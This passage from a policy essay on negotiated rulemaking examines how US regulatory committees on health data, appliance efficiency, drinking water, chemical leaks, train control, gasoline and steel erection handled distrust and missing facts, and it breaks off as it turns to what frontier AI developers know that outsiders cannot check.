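- the members, or their industry, expect to suffer if the committee fails;
- the committee decides by majority vote, so no single member can block it;
- the law requires seats for experts with less at stake, such as professors with tenure;
- the members have some reason to take the work seriously besides advancing their own interests.

Together, the first, third and fourth conditions gave the experts more influence than their votes alone. Industry could have outvoted them four to three. But Thaw thinks that if the experts had objected, the Secretary could have rejected the recommendation and defended that decision in court. Without such a dissent, rejecting it would have been legally risky. The industry members therefore needed the experts' agreement to be confident that their work would become law.

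The evidence that the public benefited is weaker. Thaw reports, from another of his papers, that health-care organizations were nearly four times as effective at preventing data breaches as industries whose only duty was to report them. This may show that detailed security rules work, but the Department might have written an equally good one alone. Thaw also interviewed heads of information security, and those in health care were unusually positive about their rules, but firms can like a rule because it is easy to comply with. This one let each organization write its own compliance plan, scaled to its size and complexity, which an industry acting purely in its own interest might also have requested.

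He quotes a security director at the insurer United HealthCare, who testified that protecting members' data was "of the utmost importance", but an insurer with poor security would have said the same.

Shared risk offers a simpler explanation for the industry's cooperation. A thief can steal the same medical record from a hospital, an insurer or the rubbish behind a doctor's office. An insurer that protects its records well can still suffer if a careless clinic loses them, so it has a selfish reason to want strict rules for everyone. Thaw acknowledges that this may limit how far his conclusions apply. They would apply much less to a committee like the one on coke ovens, since a steel company loses nothing when a competitor's oven doors leak.

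One case can't show which of the five conditions mattered, because all of them were present, along with the shared risk of theft. Thaw calls the conditions preliminary and says they may not all be necessary. Other committees give some reason to doubt that two of them are. The Cape Cod committee managed without majority voting and without a law requiring the Park Service to adopt its work, although the Park Service had promised to propose whatever the members agreed on.

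Majority voting would be risky where distrust is high. It stops a firm from holding up the talks, but it also removes the veto that, in Harter's view, persuades most parties to join. The outcome then depends on who has the most seats and whether the experts are independent. Thaw concedes that professors may depend on companies for research money, and that a veto may suit parties who disagree about fundamental values.

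The condition about experts looks the most useful to other committees, and it doesn't require majority voting. An agency could seat two or three specialists without giving them a veto and ask them to state publicly whether the evidence supports the draft. They would still need access to the firms' data, since a professor who knows a great deal about filters may not know how one company's filters performed.

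The health committee's prestige is harder to copy. Members considered it an honour to serve on a body that had existed for decades, whereas a negotiated rulemaking committee normally disbands when its rule is finished. ACUS has recommended that agencies consider keeping standing committees and forming smaller groups from them for each negotiation, as the Department of Energy and the Federal Aviation Administration have done. Its main aim was to save paperwork, but advocates who served on successive rules would also learn the technology.

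### Opening the regulator's files

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a bolder remedy, which they called tripartism. They would give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. They reasoned that regulators and firms can often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes capture easier. Under tripartism, a firm gains less by winning over the regulator, because the group can expose a bad deal or sue.

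Access to information is the most useful part for a committee. An agency can sometimes demand figures from firms, as the EPA did from the woodstove makers, but an environmental group can't. Sharing such figures would help any group with someone to analyse them. A group without staff might just receive more documents it can't analyse, which is the problem Wagner describes.

A firm can capture the group as well. The group's leaders may come to value their seat in the negotiations, or the money that pays for their expert, more than the interests of the people they represent. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that gave in to the firm could lose it to a rival. That would discourage the most blatant deals. But the rival must be able to tell that the first group gave in, and for a technical rule it would need to see the same files and have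 its own expert to read them. Some of those files will contain trade secrets, and a group that promises confidentiality to see them may be unable to show its own members why it signed the agreement.

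## How a committee gets facts that opponents accept

An environmental group that signs an agreement because its expert has read secret files is asking its members to trust the expert. With joint fact-finding, the group helps design the study that produces the facts, so its members may accept them more easily, even if some of the data stay secret. Participants interviewed by Langbein and Kerwin said they had learned a lot from one another, but a joint study also lets participants check what they learn. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act doesn't mention such studies, so a committee that wants one has to work out the terms itself.

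In 2012 the Department of Energy and makers of commercial heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment were in a dispute that was largely about facts of this kind. Alan Strasser's *Convening Report on the Feasibility of a Negotiated Rulemaking* (2012) draws on confidential interviews with 40 manufacturers, buyers, testing laboratories, efficiency advocates and others. Several people in the industry told Strasser, a government lawyer acting as convener, that relations with the Department were the worst in 20 years.

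The Department was about to make manufacturers certify that their products met its efficiency standards. Each manufacturer would have to test at least two units of every "basic model", a group of products with essentially identical energy use. One refrigeration company said that a single year's certifications would cost it $19 million and take 26 years. Another was ready to comply at once. Somebody else asked how companies that said they had too many models to certify managed to get a safety certificate for each one. Officials and advocates had no good way to tell which company was typical.

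### Agreeing on a study before running it

The parties first have to agree on what they want to know, and in 2012 they disagreed even about that. The Department wanted to discuss only certification. The private parties all wanted to discuss testing, sample sizes, computer simulation and the meaning of "basic model" too, because each affected the cost of certification.

One manufacturer gave the example of a product that comes in ten sizes. The testing programme run by AHRI, the industry's trade association, required tests of only the smallest and largest sizes, at $10,000 each, for a total of $20,000. Under the Department's rule, the manufacturer might have to test two units of every size, for $200,000. A joint study of the cost of certification could therefore have produced either of two answers, one ten times the other, depending on a definition that the Department did not want to reopen.

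The parties also have to agree on the method. Refrigeration manufacturers told Strasser that their results varied by 4% to 5% when they tested the same unit twice, and by 8% or 9% as temperature and humidity moved within the range the test allowed. Three supposedly identical units could differ by 13% to 15%. Efficiency advocates pointed out that a company with very good test equipment might use the permitted range to get barely adequate products through the test. In a joint study, opponents can prevent this by agreeing on an exact temperature and humidity beforehand. Some manufacturers already tested near the middle of the range.

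Sample size and tolerance are harder to settle, because they determine who suffers from the test's mistakes. Suppose about two-thirds of any model's units are within 5% of that model's average efficiency. One model's average is 3% below the standard, and another's is 3% above it. The laboratory passes a model if the average of its test results meets the standard or misses it by no more than the tolerance.

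| Units tested | Tolerance | Chance that the worse model passes | Chance that the better model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 5% | 66% | 5% |
| 2 | None | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | None | 12% | 12% |

(The model averages and the variation are invented, and the percentages assume that the variation follows a bell curve.)

AHRI allowed a 5% tolerance in its own programme, and the Department planned to allow none. In the example, the tolerance protects nearly every manufacturer of the better model, but it also lets through most of the worse ones. Testing more units makes both mistakes rarer, but each test costs $10,000. A statistician can calculate how often each mistake would happen, but the committee members still have to bargain over which one matters more.

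The committee then has to choose who will do the work. The laboratories that Strasser interviewed tested products for AHRI, which paid and instructed them. The Department also hired laboratories for its enforcement tests. Some interviewees said that laboratories had a financial interest in a rule requiring more tests. In a specialised field, everyone competent may have worked for one side or another, so it probably makes more sense to look for an analyst whom every member can tolerate than for one with no ties, and to pay a fixed fee from a shared budget whatever the result. The committee could also send the same unit to several laboratories and compare their results. One manufacturer said the worst part of certification was not knowing whether outside laboratories would get repeatable results, although it had never compared laboratories itself.

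Opponents also need enough raw data to repeat the calculation. They should see a list of every test, including those that went badly and those the analyst left out. The efficiency advocates suggested something similar when manufacturers wanted to certify most products by computer simulation instead of in a laboratory. The advocates accepted this if someone could verify the simulations, and they suggested open-source software that manufacturers could calibrate against their own design models. Anyone could then inspect the formulas without seeing a company's designs.

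Before the study begins, the members should say what each possible result would mean for the rule. For example, they might agree to include a tolerance if laboratories differ by more than 5% on the same unit, to omit it if they differ by less than 2%, and to negotiate if the difference falls in between. The parties to the dredging dispute that Harter described did something similar when they agreed to abide by the eelgrass study. This is uncomfortable because everyone has to accept in advance a result they may dislike. If they skip this step, the losing side can object to the method after seeing the results. If a member can't name any result that would change its position, the others should ask whether the study is worth paying for.

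The analyst should start work only after that. All this takes time, which a committee may not have. The woodstove committee did not know whether catalytic stoves would stay clean as they aged. Caldart and Ashford report that it adopted the industry's position fairly early instead of resolving the question. A proper test would have required running stoves for several winters, but the committee met for only about five months. In such cases, a committee may do better to write a rule that orders someone to collect the data.

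### Using secrets without publishing them

One refrigeration manufacturer told Strasser that it had stayed out of AHRI because the association asks its members for sales data, which the company didn't want other members to see. A firm that won't show its figures to its industry's trade association is unlikely to give them to a committee that includes its critics. Negotiators have several ways to use such figures without publishing them, but each requires opponents to take something on trust.

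A neutral analyst can receive a firm's data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, as ACUS suggested in 1985. Opponents can examine the analyst's method and test it on made-up numbers, but they cannot tell whether the firm handed over everything. A penalty for withholding data would help only if someone might eventually find out.

The convening offers a model for protecting such a person. The Department of Energy (2013) told interviewees that a federal law on dispute resolution forbade Strasser to disclose what they told him, with limited exceptions, and shielded his papers from freedom-of-information requests. The Department also barred him from discussing the interviews with its staff, which mattered because he was on loan to its legal office. He had to destroy his notes once the report came out and return documents to anyone who asked. An analyst shouldn't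 dispose of the data this way, because nobody could then repeat the work. It would be better to lock up a copy that a second analyst could open if the parties disputed the result.

Firms can also pool their figures. Suppose a control would cost three firms 20, 50 and 80, and an accountant publishes only the average, 50. The public can't work out any one firm's cost, but any two firms can work out the third's by sharing their own figures. If there were only two firms, each could work out the other's cost from the average and its own figure. Pooling also hides exaggeration. If every firm adds 10 to its figure, the average becomes 60, and outsiders have nothing to compare it with. Even an accurate average can mislead, because a rule that is affordable at 50 might ruin the firm whose cost is 80.

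An inspector who visits a plant can see whether a control exists, where the instruments are and what the operators' records contain, without taking a copy away. A visit is useful for checking a description of the plant but much less useful for checking a year's performance, because the inspector sees the plant on one day and a firm that knows the date can prepare for it. The other committee members also have to rely on the inspector's account.

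An agency that tests products itself doesn't need to rely on the firm's data. To decide whether a model complied, the Department of Energy usually tested between four and 21 units. But efficiency tests don't show what a product costs to make, and they are poorly suited to some products, such as custom-built units, which can cost $50,000 each and which the manufacturer usually can't sell after the test. The testers' independence also had drawbacks. They were not allowed to talk to manufacturers, and one person from the laboratories told Strasser that this created problems. The laboratories also said that tests were getting harder to run as equipment became more sophisticated. A manufacturer whose product failed could reasonably ask whether the testers had set it up wrongly.

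Committees could easily overlook buyers as a source of evidence. One buyer in Strasser's interviews spent about $850 million a year on energy. Another measured a product's electricity use on its own premises before ordering it in volume. One described contracts under which manufacturers usually agreed to meet a performance target or replace the equipment, much like the warranty Grossman proposed. Buyers' meters measure electricity use in shops where staff leave cooler doors open, so the readings aren't directly comparable with laboratory tests. Buyers also aren't neutral. They expected more testing to delay new equipment and raise its price, and some interviewees predicted that buyers would form a united caucus with the manufacturers.

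The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits all these arrangements. It generally requires negotiated rulemaking committees to meet in public and, as Caldart and Ashford summarize it, to keep their records open. Freeman and Langbein point out that even people the agency has refused a seat can watch. A firm's competitors can watch too. An agency may close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, and it may withhold confidential business information when somebody requests the records. But members who had seen secret figures in a closed session could not cite them once public negotiations resumed.

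It is usually safer for the analyst to keep the raw data and give the committee only the results. Data given to the committee become part of its records, and the firm then has to rely on the agency to keep them secret. The drawback is that the public can read everything the committee was told but cannot check whether it was true.

### The Department of Energy's working groups

Strasser warned that talks confined to the Department's original subject would very probably fail. He saw a good chance of consensus if the subject were widened, and only three of the 40 interviewees were pessimistic. Many interviewees also wanted the Department to suspend its deadline during the talks, as a sign of good faith. The Department of Energy (2014) later said that it had postponed the deadline by a year, to the end of 2013, partly to explore negotiation.

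A working group on certification followed in 2013. That September, the trade paper ACHR News (2013) reported that the group had sent in recommendations on how to group and certify models. The group also asked for more time to discuss a verification programme and possible enforcement problems. Neither subject was on the list the Department gave interviewees in 2012, so the talks had evidently widened. The Department proposed a rule in February 2014 and issued it that April.

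The working group belonged to a standing body, the Appliance Standards and Rulemaking Federal Advisory Committee (ASRAC). At a February 2013 meeting, an official told the members that the Department of Energy wanted an open process and "data-driven decisionmaking", and that it preferred negotiated rules (ASRAC 2013, transcript). The Department lists 13 working groups under the committee, on products from pool pumps to manufactured housing.

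Manufacturers could bring test results, sales figures and cost estimates to these groups, though with the usual worries about secrecy, and the Department brought analysts. *More Regulations via ASRAC Negotiated Rulemaking Process*, an article in Contracting Business, describes experts from the national laboratories who could "run the numbers on the fly". A member could ask how much energy a slightly looser limit would save if it took effect two years earlier, and get the answer while the group was still discussing the proposal. The White House official with the portable computer had done much the same for the truck-engine committee. In ordinary rulemaking, an advocate who wants to test a different limit has to build a model or wait for the agency's next document.

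When opponents share a model, their distrust shifts to its inputs. If manufacturers overstate the price of a better compressor, the estimated cost of a strict limit will be too high in every run, however openly the analysts work. A member without an engineer can ask for any number of runs and still not know which assumption to question. The methods are also open to dispute. After receiving comments on its analytical methods, the Department of Energy decided in 2019 that another peer review would help, and in 2026 it asked for comments on those methods again.

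Exaggerating was probably riskier for manufacturers because people from one group could challenge them about it in a later one. A 2018 group on one kind of air conditioner had 20 members, ten of them from manufacturers or AHRI. The rest included an engineering consultant and representatives of four efficiency groups, a state energy commission and utilities. Five of the 20 also served on a 15-member group on commercial air conditioners in 2022, including three from manufacturers and one from NRDC.

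At least three of the Department's working groups produced agreed recommendations, though its list of groups doesn't show how many did in total. One was the certification group. Another, on walk-in coolers and freezers, wrote ASRAC's *Refrigeration Systems Walk-in Coolers and Freezers Term Sheet* (2015), which covers six classes of equipment. The third had 17 members and dealt with commercial air conditioners and furnaces. According to Charlie McCrudden of the Air Conditioning Contractors of America, its members came together to find an alternative to standards that the Department had already proposed. They needed only six meetings, and ACHR News' *DOE, Industry Finalize Standards for Commercial HVAC Products* (2015) reported that both AHRI and the efficiency advocates applauded the result.

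That last agreement is good evidence that opponents can settle numbers quickly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared analysis, because the members were also under pressure from the Department's published proposal to reach a deal. Separating the two effects would require a close reading of the groups' public transcripts.

It is unclear whether the committee still operates. The Department of Energy's *Appliance Standards and Rulemaking Federal Advisory Committee* (2024), a notice published that April, renewed the committee's charter for two years, so the charter would have expired in spring 2026 unless it was renewed again. The Department expected the committee to meet twice a year, but the latest meeting on its website was in October 2023.

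A group that relies on the agency's analysts can lose them when the agency's policy changes. EHN's *Trump sidesteps legal limits in bid to gut appliance energy rules*, summarizing a ProPublica investigation, says that the Trump administration moved to cancel a $247 million contract with Guidehouse, the consulting firm that manages testing and enforcement for the standards programme. In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed new procedures for setting standards. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) includes a section on negotiated rulemaking, so the Department has not abandoned the method. But the Department's announcement, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), presented the change as a way to end such requirements permanently. A manufacturer that expects no new standards has little reason to disclose its costs.

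### The Maine dams

Confidentiality was less of a problem when International Paper compiled data with regulators and environmental groups to relicense its Maine dams. This was a licensing case, not a rulemaking, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had to decide the conditions under which the company could keep using the dams. Earlier relicensings had been expensive fights, and some had ended with the owner closing and dismantling a dam. Schuck and Kochevar recount that this time the two sides worked as one team, at one point meeting every week.

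Only one company was involved, so it had no competitors at the table to hide its figures from. The environmental groups could inspect the river themselves, which they usually can't do with a factory. The Commission had licensed these dams before, so it already knew who would object and roughly to what.

Still, Schuck and Kochevar point to the Commission's success in gathering the right parties, its willingness to keep paying for the process, and the company's specific concessions, rather than to the data in particular. The shared data may have helped mainly by showing which concessions were worth asking for. Weekly meetings would also be a heavy burden for a small group, and an industry-wide rule would need data from many sites owned by competing companies.

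### Shared facts without agreement

In the autumn of 2011 the Department of Energy began months of negotiations on efficiency standards for three types of distribution transformer, the equipment that lowers the voltage of electricity before it reaches customers. According to Strasser, the committee negotiated a level for only one type, and the Department had to set the other two itself. One committee was considering similar questions about similar equipment for the same agency, so a common technical basis evidently wasn't enough by itself to produce agreement.

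Strasser's brief account doesn't explain the split, but a distinction he makes elsewhere may. Negotiations over an efficiency number tend to divide an industry, because each possible number shifts market share from some companies to others. In the certification dispute, by contrast, manufacturers, buyers and advocates largely wanted the same changes from the Department, and better information helped them work out the details.

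Better information can prevent an agreement when a rule would help some firms in an industry and hurt others. Suppose two manufacturers, each with a seat on the committee, consider a strict limit. Neither knows whose design will suit it better. Each sees an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10, so each expects to gain 5 on average and is willing to sign. Then a joint study shows that the first will gain 20 and the second will lose 10. Both accept the study, and the second now refuses to sign. The limit would still leave the two better off by 10 in total, but the first would have to offer the second something it values at 10 or more, perhaps a later starting date or a concession on another product. If the committee has nothing else to trade, the talks fail.

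The two could have avoided this by committing themselves before they saw the results, which is another reason to agree in advance on what each result will mean. But a manufacturer that already suspects its design will lose won't make that commitment, and the others may be able to infer from its refusal roughly what the study would have found.

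## How to write a rule while facts are missing

Unlike the two manufacturers, opponents often hold firm and opposite views about what a study will find. They can still sign in advance because each side expects the results to support its position.

Suppose the firms on a committee think there is a 20% chance that a chemical is harmful at current levels, and the advocates think the chance is 70%. A strict rule would cost the firms 100 and a mild one would cost them 10, and each rule is worth as much to the advocates as it costs the firms. The committee could compromise on a rule that costs the firms 50, or it could order a study and agree that the strict rule will apply if the study finds harm and the mild rule if it doesn't. The firms expect this conditional rule to cost them 28 (20% of 100 plus 80% of 10), while the advocates expect it to be worth 73 (70% of 100 plus 30% of 10). Both prefer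 it to the compromise because they disagree about the chance of harm, so a disagreement that could have led to a lawsuit can help them settle.

The study may never arrive, though, so the committee also has to decide what happens then. Its choice determines who gains by stalling.

| Rule that applies if the study never arrives | Firms' gain from stalling | Advocates' gain from stalling |
|---|---|---|
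| Mild (10) | 18 | −63 |
| Compromise (50) | −22 | −23 |
| Strict (100) | −72 | 27 |

With any default between 28 and 73, both sides want the study finished. But these figures assume that the firms don't know whether the chemical is harmful. A firm that already knows it is harmful expects the study to lead to the strict rule, so it will stall under any milder default. A committee that suspects this can make the strict rule the default, which is fairly safe if the advocates can't delay the study. It can also legally require the firms to produce the data.

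### Drinking water: data first, then a second round

Water utilities add chlorine to kill germs, but chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products such as chloroform, which causes cancer in some laboratory animals. If a utility uses less chlorine, it makes fewer by-products but may let more germs survive. Since 1979 the EPA had limited one family of by-products, the trihalomethanes, to 100 micrograms per litre in systems serving at least 10,000 people. Congress wanted the agency to regulate more by-products. By 1991 the EPA worried that a much lower limit would push utilities towards ozone and other disinfectants, whose by-products nobody understood well.

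EPA turned to negotiation largely because it saw no clear way to proceed. Its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts* (1994) explains that the conveners held more than 40 interviews and found that many parties strongly doubted the available science. Some wanted only marginal improvements until the risks were clearer, while others wanted a new approach, with utilities removing organic matter before disinfecting. The committee met from November 1992 to June 1993. EPA's contract with the facilitators paid for three experts, mainly to help members whose organizations had none.

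The members started with 16 options and by February 1993 had an agreement in principle on a first stage. It would cut the limit for trihalomethanes to 80 micrograms per litre and add a limit of 60 for another family, the haloacetic acids. Utilities could mostly meet these limits without changing disinfectants. This mattered because a utility that has built an ozone plant can't easily reverse the decision once the health studies are finished. The members promised to meet again in a few years, when they had more data, or sooner if anyone found evidence of short-term health effects.

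Members who wanted stricter limits worried that once the first stage was in place, the others might have no reason to come back. In March the committee therefore agreed on what it called a backstop, under which the EPA would propose second-stage limits of 40 and 30 for large systems that use surface water. (One member withdrew at the same meeting.) The proposal would have bound nobody until the EPA issued a final rule, but a utility that stayed away from the second round would have left it as the starting point.

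The missing data were to come from a separate rule. Under the EPA's *Information Collection Rule* (1996), about 500 large utilities had to test their water for microbes, organic matter and by-products every month for 18 months, beginning in early 1997. They also had to run trials of carbon filters or membranes. The EPA expected this to cost $130 million, or about $260,000 per utility. It planned to put the results online for anyone to analyse, and to publish its own analysis of the first eight months of data. It would then wait for the remaining ten months of data before changing the rule on microbes, in case they differed.

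This arrangement dealt with distrust fairly well. The utilities controlled the taps, but they had to test on a fixed schedule and report everything, so they couldn't choose which results to show. The dispute moved to the earlier question of which tests to require and how fast, and the American Water Works Association briefly went to court over it.

The committee had also negotiated a timetable for all the rules, which EPA (1994) included in its proposal for the data rule. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require the agency to follow that timetable. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998) made the first-stage limits final in December 1998. The second round also took place, and according to an EPA meeting notice, the agency based its second-stage proposal of August 2003 on the recommendations of an advisory committee with a broad range of members.

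The final version, EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006), came out in January 2006, nearly 13 years after the committee devised the backstop. It kept the limits at 80 and 60 instead of adopting 40 and 30, but it made utilities meet them at each sampling point, whereas the first stage had let them average across the whole system. This helps people at the far ends of the pipes, where by-products have had longer to form.

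An advocate could fairly complain that 13 years is a long time for people to keep drinking the water. The outcome also doesn't prove that the backstop brought anyone back to the negotiations, because by then a statute required a second rule whether or not the utilities took part. Still, the parties disagreed in 1993 about whether a second stage was needed at all, and they left that question open without giving up the improvements they already agreed on.

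### Chemical plants: each plant's leaks set its duties

The drinking-water committee needed national data, but such data would not have solved the problem facing a committee on leaks from chemical plants, because plants differ. A large plant has thousands of valves, and how many of them leak depends on their design and on how well they are maintained. A rule written for the average plant would be too strict for some and too lax for others, and a firm's claim to be one of the good ones might be untrue.

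According to Ellen Siegler's *Regulatory Negotiations* (1992), the talks began in September 1989 and the parties agreed on the text in 1991. Siegler was a lawyer at the American Petroleum Institute and one of its negotiators on this committee. The EPA proposed the rule at the end of 1992 and made it final in April 1994 (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories*, 1994).

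The committee made the duties depend on what each plant found. The schedule for valves, in section 63.168 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, shows how this works once the rule is fully in force:

| Share of a unit's valves that leak | How often the plant checks each valve |
|---|---|
| 2% or more | Monthly, or quarterly if it starts a quality improvement programme |
| 1% to under 2% | Quarterly |
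| 0.5% to under 1% | Every six months |
| Under 0.5% | Once a year |

A production unit with 5,000 valves would need 60,000 checks a year if 100 or more of them leaked, but only 5,000 if fewer than 25 did. The plant manager therefore has a reason to buy better valves and repair the bad ones properly. Industry and advocates never had to agree on how leaky the typical plant was. Most plants would soon move to yearly checks if industry was right that few of their valves leaked, but most would need monthly checks if the advocates were right.

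The default is also sensible, since a plant that can't show a low leak rate has to keep checking often. The weakness is that the plant counts its own leaks. A technician who hurries from valve to valve will miss some, and the lower count then lets the plant inspect less often. Someone from outside the plant needs to re-check a sample of valves now and then, which the EPA never did with woodstoves.

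A rule of this kind can adjust only the duties its drafters thought of. Measuring leak rates would not have corrected the industry's oversight about compressors.

### Train control: prove it before using it

In the 1990s railways began to develop computer systems that could stop a train automatically before it hit another train or took a curve too fast. Signals at the time mostly relied on electrical relays, which had a safety record of more than half a century, while the new computers had none. Their suppliers knew how the software worked, but even they couldn't know how often it would fail in service.

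The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) gave the problem to a standing advisory committee of railways, unions, suppliers and others, which it had set up in 1996. The agency's *Standards for Development and Use of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control Systems* (2005) describes the procedure. A working group drafts a recommendation by consensus, with FRA staff taking part, and the full committee accepts or rejects it by a simple majority. If the working group can't agree, the FRA writes the rule in the ordinary way. The committee took on the task in September 1997. The FRA published the committee's agreed text as a proposal in August 2001 and issued the final rule in March 2005.

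The final rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and whoever wants to use it has to show that it is. The committee didn't try to specify how a safe computer should be designed. Section 236.909 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a safety analysis that establishes "with a high degree of confidence" that risk will not rise. If the FRA wants an independent review, an appendix sets out how the assessor should check the supplier's testing.

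A supplier that wants to sell its system has a strong incentive to produce the evidence, because otherwise the railway keeps its old signals. In effect, the FRA acts as Milgrom's sceptical decision-maker. The old signals also give the parties a baseline for comparison. They still have to agree on what that baseline is, because a mediocre computer can be an improvement on a line where the existing signals are poor. The FRA discussed this question under a separate heading in its reply to public comments.

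The drawback of this default is that a railway could comply by doing nothing, since the rule did not require anyone to install the new systems. The advisory committee had estimated in 1999 that the simplest version would cost the major railways about $1.2 billion over 20 years and prevent accidents worth about $500 million. The most capable version would cost $7.8 billion and save $850 million. The FRA concluded that it couldn't justify a mandate on safety grounds and encouraged adoption instead, partly through about $40 million in federal funding for prototypes since 1994.

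The 2005 committee had worked out how to judge a new train control system but left each railway to decide whether to install one. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people, and the following month Congress ordered railways to install automatic train control on many lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2009) proposed new requirements for those lines and offered them to other railways as an alternative to the 2005 rule.

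### Gasoline: a deal reopened from outside

The 1991 agreement on cleaner-burning gasoline also had to deal with missing facts, and politicians began to rework it before the first stage had started. In 1990, Congress had given the EPA 12 months to write rules for this fuel. When the agency invited parties to negotiate, it warned them that its officials would not have time to meet everyone privately. Siegler thinks this warning may have persuaded some of them to join. The parties agreed on a set of principles in August 1991.

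Nobody could yet predict very well how changing a fuel's recipe would change exhaust emissions, so the rule used two models in turn. From 1995, refiners could use a "simple model" to show compliance, based on a few properties such as how easily the fuel evaporates and how much oxygen and benzene it contains. From 1998, they had to use a "complex model", which drew on more vehicle tests and included other properties, such as sulphur content. Refiners could start planning at once, and they knew when the complex model would take over, though not exactly what they would have to do to comply under it.

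Part of the bargain came from clearing up a misunderstanding during the talks. The oil companies badly wanted to meet the limits on average rather than in every gallon. According to Siegler, the other parties at first didn't realise how much this mattered to the industry. Once they did, they agreed to it in exchange for other provisions.

The consensus broke down over ethanol. Blending ethanol into gasoline makes it evaporate more readily, so the limits on evaporation made it hard for refiners to use ethanol in summer. The ethanol producers had joined the agreement, but they and their supporters in the corn-growing states took their complaint to the White House. In October 1992, a month before the presidential election, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would relax the limits for ethanol blends. Siegler had just written that other negotiators were likely to see such outside efforts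 as bad faith, even if an agreement's wording allowed them.

After Bush lost the election, the Clinton administration dropped his plan and tried another. Caldart and Ashford note that the rule the EPA issued in early 1994 differed from the one the committee had negotiated. Later that year the agency added a requirement that 30% of the oxygen in the new fuel come from renewable sources, which in practice meant mostly ethanol. The oil industry sued, and in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (1995) the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency had no authority to impose the requirement.

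Staging makes this more likely. More than three years passed between the agreement and the first gallon of fuel, with an election in the middle, and each later stage gives a disappointed party another chance to seek changes. Negotiators can promise each other not to lobby for changes, and a group that breaks its promise may find that nobody wants to negotiate with it again, but a president hasn't made that promise. The drinking-water committee's timetable was better protected after 1996 because anyone who wanted to abandon it had to persuade Congress.

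The two-model design survived the political fight over one ingredient's market share, and refiners moved to the complex model in 1998. A conditional clause may be easier to defend when outsiders can't tell in advance whom it will hurt.

### Steel beams: the test that never came

Ironworkers walk on high steel beams, and painted beams are slippery when wet. In the 1990s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) negotiated a new rule on steel erection, and the committee recommended requiring slip-resistant paint. According to OSHA (2001), the members relied on a study and other evidence, but left out metal decking because they thought a requirement for it wasn't yet feasible.

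The clause they agreed on, which OSHA issued in January 2001, required a score of at least 0.50 on wet painted steel. Employers would measure this with a device called the English XL, or get an equivalent score from another machine, using a test method from ASTM, a private standards body. ASTM had published provisional methods for two machines, but had not yet approved a "precision and bias" statement for either, which is the evidence that a method gives repeatable results. Paint makers also said they needed time to develop suitable coatings. OSHA therefore applied the requirement only to steel that builders put up after 18 July 2006, which gave ASTM and the paint makers five and a half years.

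Comments at the time suggested that five years would be enough, and a 1998 study had found the English XL's precision satisfactory. But steel companies and a flooring trade association challenged the clause in court. The flooring makers presumably worried that plaintiffs in slip-and-fall cases would cite an officially approved tester. OSHA settled with the challengers in April 2003 by promising to re-examine the evidence and to confirm, change or revoke the clause by January 2006.

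OSHA's *Steel Erection; Slip Resistance of Skeletal Structural Steel* (2006) reports that neither method had an approved statement. ASTM had also objected that each method was tied to one brand of machine, which ASTM's rules forbade, and it intended to withdraw both if its technical committee had no general method ready by September 2006. The committee first needed a set of reference surfaces to check any machine against. It had to raise $45,000 for the research, and OSHA found no sign that it had the money or had begun.

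The other questions couldn't be settled without a reliable test. Some paints seemed to reach 0.50, but some manufacturers didn't know how to develop such a paint without a reliable way to measure slip resistance. Until people knew which paints reached 0.50, nobody could check whether those paints would protect a bridge from road salt. The two sides also disagreed about the measuring machines. The American Society of Safety Engineers cited trials in which the English XL was more precise than any other standard device, and the paint and flooring industries cited studies in which its readings shifted with temperature or from one machine to the next.

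The ironworkers' union asked for three more years. OSHA refused because ASTM might need three or four years to approve a method even after someone had written one. OSHA instead revoked the clause six months before it would have taken effect.

OSHA had expected the clause to cost employers $29.5 million a year, 38% of the cost of the whole steel erection rule. The missing $45,000 was less than one day's compliance would have cost. The companies that could most easily have paid it had little reason to, because without a test they had nothing to comply with. This default was even milder than the mild rule in the example at the start.

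| Clause | Who had to measure | Who paid | Date for the measurement | If it didn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | About 500 utilities, by law | The utilities | 18 months from early 1997 | The EPA's proposal of 40 and 30 still stood |
| Chemical leaks | Each plant, by law | The plant | Every month to every year | Frequent checks continued |
| Train control | Whoever wanted to use the system | The same, with some federal money for prototypes | None | The old signals stayed |
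| Steel beams | An ASTM committee, with no legal duty | Nobody | None for ASTM; July 2006 for employers | No requirement at all |

The steel clause had a deadline, but it bound the employers, not the people developing the test. The train control rule had no deadline and still produced a workable way to judge new systems, because suppliers wanted to sell them. So a deadline probably matters less than whether someone who can pay for the measurements is worse off without them.

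Another possible explanation is that the steel committee had the hardest scientific problem. The utilities and chemical plants mostly used instruments that already worked, and just didn't know what they would find. For steel, nobody had settled whether the slip testers worked at all. More money might only have shown sooner that they didn't, though that would still have been useful in 2002, when OSHA had time to look for another method. This possibility is a reason to be more cautious about a clause that depends on an unproven test, as rules on AI models may have to, than about one that depends on an unknown result.

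A fallback could have protected the ironworkers whether or not a test was ever validated. One commenter suggested exempting employers from the paint requirement if their workers used fall protection at every height. The committee could have made fall protection the default in the 1990s by agreeing that, until a validated test existed, anyone walking on wet painted steel had to be tied on. Contractors would then have had a reason to want the test. By 2006 it was too late, because OSHA had accepted the committee's recommendation on when workers must tie on and had not reopened that part of the rule.

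## What AI developers know that others cannot check

NRDC could argue about woodstoves because Oregon had tested them, and anyone who doubted a manufacturer could buy a stove and test it. Critics of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a weaker position. They can buy access to the public versions of these models, but for most other evidence they depend on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which usually provide it voluntarily and set the terms.

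### What the developers hold

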